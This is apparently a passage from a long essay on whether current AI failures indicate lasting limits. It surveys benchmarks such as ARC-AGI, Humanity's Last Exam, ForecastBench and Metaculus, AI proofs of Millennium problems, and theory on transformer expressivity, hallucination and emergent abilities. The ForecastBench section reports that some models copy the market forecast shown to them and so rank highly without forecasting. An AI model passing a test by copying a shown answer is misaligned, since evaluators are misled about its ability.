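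Whether Chollet's claim held up depends on what he meant by a language model. If he meant models that answer at once after learning to predict text, it held up well, because no such model came close. If he meant language models in general, it lasted six months. He had long expected progress to come from combining neural networks with a search over possible programs, and he suspected that o3 did something similar with chains of thought. The reinforcement learning behind o3 was a general method, not a set of rules about grids. The objection that o3 was a hybrid helps identify what the older models lacked, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted to know in June 2024 what the next language models would do.

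ARC is also the best test of whether a model that passes a benchmark has overcome the weakness behind it. In March 2025, the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles require the solver to combine several rules or to apply a rule differently depending on the context. o3 scored under 5%, while ordinary people could still solve the puzzles. So the critics were right that o3 had learned to solve one kind of puzzle without gaining the broader ability that people have. But models closed this gap much faster than the gap on the original ARC puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, eleven months after ARC-AGI-2 came out.

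The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Leading models scored below 1% at launch. ARC-AGI-2 scores were nearly as low at first, so a low score at launch is weak evidence of how long the games will stay hard for models.

The organisers were already working on the second version before o3's result, so it would be unfair to accuse them of moving the goalposts with the new versions. Chollet has also said he will accept that general intelligence has arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

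### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues (2025) presented *Humanity's Last Exam* as the last broad academic test with fixed answers that anyone would need. Experts from many fields wrote its 2,500 questions, on subjects from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. The best model at the start scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

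The starting score was low partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. They tried each one on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A test built this way contains only questions that the models of late 2024 got wrong, so almost any different model will do better. Phan and colleagues understood this and wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

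Tools make the comparison harder to interpret, because a model that can search the web and run code may look up a fact that an earlier model had to remember. Some of the rise from 8% to 74.2% may therefore come from search and calculation, and only running the same model without tools would show how much. How much the tools contributed matters a lot for judging the claim that language models lack the knowledge or reasoning, though it matters little to someone who just wants the questions answered, since experts also use libraries and computers.

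### Forecasting world events

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. In 2024, the statistician Nate Silver told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match them. A year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025), Silver still thought this was "probably about right". Cowen expected AI to take one to two years.

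Silver argued that a mathematics problem stays the same while someone works on it, but a forecaster deals with a world that keeps changing. He had noticed that language models were very bad at poker, where players must adapt quickly to each other. He also doubted that a model could learn good judgement by imitation. He thought he might reach a B+ in judging art by imitating his partner, an artist, but a B+ trader often loses money. Cowen thought superforecasters were less exceptional than Silver suggested. He said they "just have good methods", and that five of them could perhaps write a long enough prompt to close the gap.

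The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests models on questions about events that haven't happened yet, which rules out contamination. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms. Software generates the other half from data series, such as whether a share price will rise. The institute scores answers with a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and a perfect forecaster gets 0. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty because different forecasters answer different questions.

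*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continued, they would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.

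Language models likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than predicted, at least on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. For Cassi's system, which ranked highest, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. This is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

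*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. The institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on the questions that newer models answer, and it acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment also thinks that too many questions are about subjects such as sports results and temperature records, which depend more on looking up data than on judgement.

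Its most serious objection is that some models copy the current market forecast, which the tournament version of ForecastBench shows them for some questions. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a 0.994 correlation with these forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market forecast they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that simply repeated the market forecast would rank very high without forecasting anything. But copying can't explain the results on questions generated from data series, which have no market forecast to copy. According to the institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on those questions in May 2026.

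Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid several of these problems. Its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots can't see their answers. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus combines ten professionals by taking their median forecast, and does the same for the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means that they did equally well:

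| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Good Judgment cited Metaculus as finding that professionals beat the bots "by a large margin". That was true through mid-2025, but the professionals had no statistically significant lead in either 2026 season. They still look better as individuals. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The spring comparison covered only 99 questions, all about events a few months away at most, so it can't show who is better at forecasting the next five years.

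Silver's estimate looks much too long. Any advantage that teams of superforecasters still have would need to last until at least 2034 for him to be right, but on Metaculus most of the measured gap disappeared within about a year. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then but that the bots are close now. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these bots.

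The strongest forecasting systems are hybrids of language models and scaffolds. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results, asks several models for forecasts and has another model combine them. Metaculus reports that GreeneiBot2, which won its spring tournament, also runs several kinds of research in parallel and averages repeated forecasts. Metaculus enters simpler bots of its own, most of which give one model a news summary and a fixed prompt. At least one of these bots had reached the top ten in each earlier tournament, but none did in spring 2026. So the scaffold probably matters, though the other entrants may also have used newer models. Silver's forecast can't be defended on these grounds, because it was about AI and didn't exclude scaffolds. In the same conversation, he predicted that developers would put "model on top of model". The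 scaffold's contribution would matter for a claim that language models can't forecast well without help.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Carlini suggested in March 2025 that the last barrier might be new knowledge, and that perhaps language models could only ever do what people already knew how to do. He found this hard to state precisely, because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because nobody has an answer for the model to copy, and software can check a proof written in Lean.

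Researchers expected this barrier to last for decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute had chosen those seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. A year after the survey, a panel of 339 experts was more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports a median probability of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

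Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Fourteen months after the forecast, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving sensible values, within a finite time. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its core narrows as it spins faster. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof-checking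 program Lean confirmed the proof. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The computing for the Navier–Stokes work cost millions of dollars.

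Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discovered with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

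Both proofs relied on more than a single model answering a question. Lean checked them, but a proof checker only tests whether an argument is valid, so it didn't contribute the ideas. The human contribution is harder to measure, because Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis and the announcement doesn't separate their contributions.

In the Navier–Stokes case, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly using OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If the model learned from their drafts, some of the ideas may have been human. The 2024 forecast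 would still have been wrong by decades, unless a solution reached with a small amount of indirect help doesn't count as solved by AI.

Mukunda (2026) gives a more interesting reply in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, accepting the results but arguing that AI has done best in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting because they offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer doesn't, because experiments on living things take years. Sutton had already argued in 2025 that mathematics was a special case, so this seems to be more than an excuse prompted by the Navier–Stokes proof, which came two weeks before Mukunda published. Mukunda's argument can also be tested, because it implies that AI should advance much more slowly in fields where it takes a long time to find out whether an answer was right.

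Forecasting partly tests that prediction. Questions about elections or wars have clear answers, but the answers arrive weeks or months later, and a good forecast can turn out wrong by bad luck. Silver expected this kind of problem to hold AI back for a decade or more. The bots nearly caught up anyway, although the answers still came far sooner than the results of a cancer trial.

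## Do proofs about the architecture set practical limits?

The proofs show limits on what a transformer can do when it has to answer at once. But the strongest proof doesn't cover systems that write out intermediate steps or run programs, as most current ones do. Models also failed in several well-known experiments that seemed to confirm limits built into the design, but most of those failures had other causes.

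### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words of the input at once. A longer text therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this restricts a transformer that answers right after reading its input to problems in a class called TC0, if its internal numbers have realistic precision. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. The circuit for a longer input may have more gates, but not more layers of gates.

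The shell game is probably outside TC0. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps pairs of cups many times, and asks where the ball is. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow an unlimited number of swaps in one pass, assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of circuits whose number of layers may grow slowly with the length of the input. Most theorists believe that assumption, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that TC0 might contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

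Merrill and Sabharwal state the limits of their result. It applies only to inputs above some unspecified size, so it can't be used to predict whether a given model will fail after 50 swaps or 50 million. It covers only solutions that are exact in every case. It also doesn't cover models that read their own earlier output, which every chatbot does from the second word of its reply.

Even in one pass, a transformer can often avoid the problem. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), it can look back over its whole input and retrieve information instead of tracking it. For example, to say where the keys are at the end of a story, a model may only need to find the last sentence that mentions them.

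### What written steps and tools add

Each word a model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass through all the layers. In the shell game, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so the model can easily work it out in one pass.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much a slightly idealised transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps. The exclusions in the table again depend on unproved but widely believed assumptions.

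| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more; it still can't tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | The shell game, and any other process with a fixed number of possible states |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

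For an input of 1,000 words, log n is about 10 steps and n² is a million. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that million-step chains are probably impractical with a large model. They also prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Yang and colleagues showed that training can produce a model that uses a shortcut even when it could represent the right rule.

With a programming tool, the model only has to write a short loop, and an ordinary computer does the tracking. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on problems with long chains of dependent steps. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127. At a depth of 255, one model solved one problem and the other solved none. When the models could write, run and revise code, accuracy on deep problems was 88%.

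Informal arguments from the architecture are easier to overturn than proofs. The essay *What can LLMs never do?* attributes failures at Wordle, sudoku and Conway's Game of Life partly to models producing each word in a single pass, though the essay accepts that writing out steps helps. It also recounts that the programmer Victor Taelin announced that "GPTs will NEVER solve the A::B problem", a puzzle he had devised. He offered $10,000 to anyone who proved him wrong, and somebody claimed the money within a day.

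### Multiplication and "Faith and Fate"

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested language models on tasks that combine many small steps, including multiplication. It drew each calculation as a graph of steps to compare accuracy with the number of sequential steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. The paper concluded that the models matched pieces of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method, and that errors compound over many steps. Others cited the study as evidence that transformers can't combine steps at all.

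*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that multiplication lies inside TC0. The one-pass proof therefore doesn't rule out multiplication, even for a model that answers without intermediate steps.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different explanation. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier words when it produces the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that attention is always slightly off, that these errors add up along the text, and that the model writes a wrong symbol when the total crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is

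accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²)),

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. Someone who tested only lengths 50 and 400 would see a collapse, although nothing about the model's method changes in between.

The general formula has one more adjustable number. Raju and Netrapalli tested it with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results well, including those for multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. It didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths, but it fitted again once the prompt prescribed one method. A good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism, but one experiment supports it. They told the smaller Gemini model to treat each number as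 a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, and it then multiplied more accurately than the larger model did with a plain prompt. A change of prompt can't give an architecture new abilities, so the earlier failures at those lengths weren't due to a structural limit.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse. It also affected real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%.

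The cause is how the models learn. In pre-training they only predict forwards, so a sentence that names the composer before the work does little to help a model recall the composer from the work. The same model can easily reverse the fact when the sentence is in its prompt, so the architecture can do the task.

In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained models on text in both directions, which largely removed the reversal curse in their tests. A model that can search the web can also find the sentence stating a fact, whichever half of the fact the question gives. The curse still matters for an obscure fact that a model has to recall from memory and that its training data gave in only one direction.

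### Planning and PlanBench

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models can't plan on their own. He reasons that a model's architecture makes it do about the same amount of calculation for each word however hard the problem is, so it can't be doing the search that a hard problem needs. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Software checks every plan.

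GPT-4 solved about a third of the standard problems, but almost none when terms such as "pick up" were replaced with unrelated words. The logic was the same, so the drop suggests that GPT-4 had relied on familiar wording.

In September 2024, the group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On standard problems that needed at least 20 moves, its score dropped to about 24%. Kambhampati treats such reasoning models as a different kind of system from the language models he had criticised. This fits his argument, because a model that can write more words for a harder problem no longer does a fixed amount of calculation on it. But we can then infer little from his original claim about the systems people now use for planning. He had also proposed pairing a language model with an outside program that checks its plans,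 so he never claimed that such a combination would fail.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models also break down as puzzles get harder. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step, with 25 samples for each puzzle size and software that checked each move. Accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

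The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens.

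| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 disks or more, no model could have fitted the full list of moves into 64,000 tokens. A model that wrote the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer would have run out of tokens at 12 disks. Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

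But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, when the list needs less than a twentieth of the limit. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models cut long answers short on their own. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Cutting answers short can't be the main explanation, because Shojaee and colleagues found that the models usually made an illegal move early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Its success rate still dropped at around eight disks.

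Apple's results on another puzzle, River Crossing, were partly invalid. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Apple included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which are impossible to solve, and counted the models' answers as failures. In the revised paper, Apple considers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and points out that models already failed with three, where the solution takes 11 moves. The number of pairs was also a poor measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave very few safe moves.

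Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and that letting a model use tools would be like letting students use software in an exam where they have to integrate by hand. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether a model with a programming tool can solve the puzzle.

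Shojaee and colleagues found that models did no better when the prompt contained the solution method, and took this as a sign of weak logical execution. Raju and Netrapalli repeated the experiment with the disks relabelled so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. The models had to write the first c moves for ten disks, following a simple rule in the prompt. Accuracy fell along the same curve as in multiplication. If the models already know the method and fail through small slips, telling them the method again shouldn't help much. Under both explanations, the models execute long procedures unreliably, but the explanation based on small slips doesn't imply that reasoning stops at some threshold.

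Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) continued the dispute with newer models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in performance, often of more than 50%. They had reasoned beforehand that a model with a real method should get worse gradually, while an abrupt drop would point to pattern matching. But the paper also gives a formula that undermines this test. If each move is right with probability p, a solution of L moves succeeds with probability p^L, and in the Tower of Hanoi L roughly doubles with each added disk. At 99.9% accuracy per move, success falls from 77% with eight disks to 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, so a model that used a correct method but made rare mistakes would also show an abrupt drop.

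### Must language models make things up?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that every language model will sometimes give false answers, whatever its design. The proof starts with a numbered list of models, such as all those that answer within polynomial time, and a numbered list of questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

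The proof assumes a set of truths constructed to defeat the models, and it counts any reply except the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know." Otherwise, a model that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The proof also gives no error rate, so a model might be wrong once in ten answers or once in a trillion. Adding a search engine doesn't avoid this result, because the combination is still a program. The result applies to programs in general, so it isn't specific to language models.

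Kalai and colleagues (2025) make a statistical argument that is more relevant to practice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they consider facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model answers every time and that its probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training data.

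Both assumptions can change. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be little use for most questions. Developers therefore have to balance false answers against refusals. Many benchmarks encourage developers to build models that guess, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average and a refusal scores nothing. Looking things up also helps, because a model with access to a register of births doesn't need to have memorised a birthday, although it can still pick the wrong person or rely on a bad source. Without the register, no design can supply a fact that was never in its training data.

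### Which results still bind?

Before relying on such a proof, we should ask which system it covers, whether people use that system, and whether the proof concerns the worst case or typical cases.

Whether a proof covers a system can depend on small details. Assuming exact arithmetic, Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a certain family of recurrent networks, which read a text in order and update a memory, can't tell whether a string has an even number of symbols. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a network of this family that can do it by exploiting rounding, which real computers do routinely.

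The one-pass bound still applies to a transformer that has to answer immediately, such as a filter that labels each message without writing reasoning. It doesn't apply to the same model when it has enough room to write out intermediate steps, or to designs such as Olmo Hybrid, which add recurrent layers to a transformer.

Written steps don't remove every limit. With a polynomial number of them, a transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Finding the shortest plan in Blocks World probably takes longer than polynomial time in the worst case. But this limit applies to every conventional program too, and it may not affect someone who only needs a good plan, since Lawsen cites a result that a fast method can find plans close to the shortest.

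The hardest results to classify come from StateBench, introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Models must give the final values of several variables after up to 64,000 updates. In the two easier versions, an update sets a variable to a stated value. In the third, it adds to the variable's current value, and in the fourth, it can swap the values of two variables. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the easier versions. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

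The one-pass bound could explain the failure on swaps if the models wrote too few steps, but not the failure on additions, because the same paper proves that an idealised transformer can handle those in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting such theory to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field. The weakness matters for reading code, where values often depend on long chains of earlier values, but a program of a few lines can solve all four versions.

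## Why is a failure today weak evidence about next year?

When the ARC-AGI-3 video games came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on them. Later that year, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model, that the model had scored 99.9%. The March scores were accurate but a poor guide to the rest of the year. A failure is weak evidence of a lasting limit if it would probably have happened even without one, and models may fail for several reasons at tasks that they or their successors can do.

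### A failed prompt is a lower bound

A failed attempt shows what a model did with one prompt, one set of tools and a certain amount of time. Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can raise its score a lot. Medprompt did so on medical exams, and extra submissions took o1-ioi to a gold-medal score.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of such gains by how many times more training compute a plain model would need to match an improved one. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools were worth a factor of at least 20. Asking a model to think step by step was worth a factor of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Most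 of the techniques were worth more than 5, and any fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

These estimates come from other people's published results, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. The gains are also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions, but nothing on many other language tests. Some techniques only start working once a model is large enough, though, so a method that fails with this year's model may succeed with the next.

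MATH, a benchmark of problems from high school competitions, shows how this can make a careful forecast wrong. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the best model scored about 7% in January 2021. The benchmark's creators saw that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just scale. By June 2022 the best score was 50%, mostly because of one paper, on Google's model Minerva. Google had fine-tuned the model on carefully cleaned scientific text and taken the most common of its many answers to each problem. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, on two mathematics benchmarks, these two techniques together improved performance as much as using more than 2,000 times the training compute would have. The creators were right that scale alone wouldn't be enough, but anyone who took this to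 mean slow progress was wrong within 18 months.

Newer measurements suggest that differences in elicitation matter less when competent testers do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. It ran five models in both its old and new scaffolds (METR, 2026). GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one, where GPT-4o could complete tasks of about nine minutes instead of six. The other three models, all versions of Claude, showed no significant difference.

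Taking away the chain of thought has a much larger effect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. With reasoning and tools, it can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so we can't simply divide one by the other, but anyone who judged Astra by its answers without reasoning would badly underestimate it.

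### Small errors over many steps

In many useful tasks, as in the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong step spoils the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a 50-step task succeeds with probability p^50.

| Reliability per step | Success on 50 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% looks minor, but it can take the model from nearly always failing a long task to usually completing it. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can manage. Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that errors grow exponentially with the length of the output rests on similar arithmetic, which is correct for a fixed error rate but can't predict the error rate of the next model.

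Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, because they can notice a mistake and go back. Their failures aren't all random slips either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only problem, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. GPT-5 could already do the tasks on which it sometimes succeeded, so small gains in reliability might be enough there. On the tasks it always failed, it may have lacked something that more care wouldn't supply. A critic who runs a task only once can't tell which kind of failure they saw.

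### What low scores hide

When a model's score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4%, the improvement is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20% if measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The first rise adds 0.71 to the log-odds and the second adds 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Most people see no progress worth mentioning in a rise from 2% to 4%. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he failed to appreciate how much such a rise changes the log-odds.

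Suppose a model scores 1% on a test and each new version adds one unit of log-odds. The scores are then 1%, 3%, 7%, 17%, 36%, 60%, 80% and 92%. The first two new versions add six percentage points, which a sceptic could easily dismiss, but the fourth and fifth add 43.

There is some reason to expect scores to behave like this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics benchmarks using a formula from exam design. The chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

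1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds are then a(θ − b), so they rise in a straight line if ability rises steadily. The percentage follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends.

*General capability* objects that the units on such scales come from the statistical model's assumptions, as they do with IQ, and that equal steps on the scale needn't be equal steps in ability. This is a fair criticism of reading the scale as a measure of intelligence. It matters less for extrapolating scores, because then the scale only has to predict later results better than the raw percentages do.

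A score of zero is especially hard to interpret. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test 37% of the time.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some researchers thought that sudden jumps were a property of the models themselves. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did far better. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for instance, almost always failed at simple arithmetic problems that the larger versions could often solve. The paper called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and so couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If jumps like these are a property of the models, failure by today's models is very weak evidence about larger ones, but there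 is also no trend to support a prediction that larger ones will succeed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often produces the jump. An answer to an addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the chance of error compounds with each digit, as in the table above. When they scored the same answers by how many characters were wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, the smaller models also scored above chance rather than at zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

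One objection is that an accountant gains nothing from a model that gets four out of five digits of a sum right, so for the accountant the ability does arrive suddenly. Reliability can improve smoothly while usefulness jumps. But a smooth curve drawn after the jump, with a scoring rule also chosen afterwards, doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

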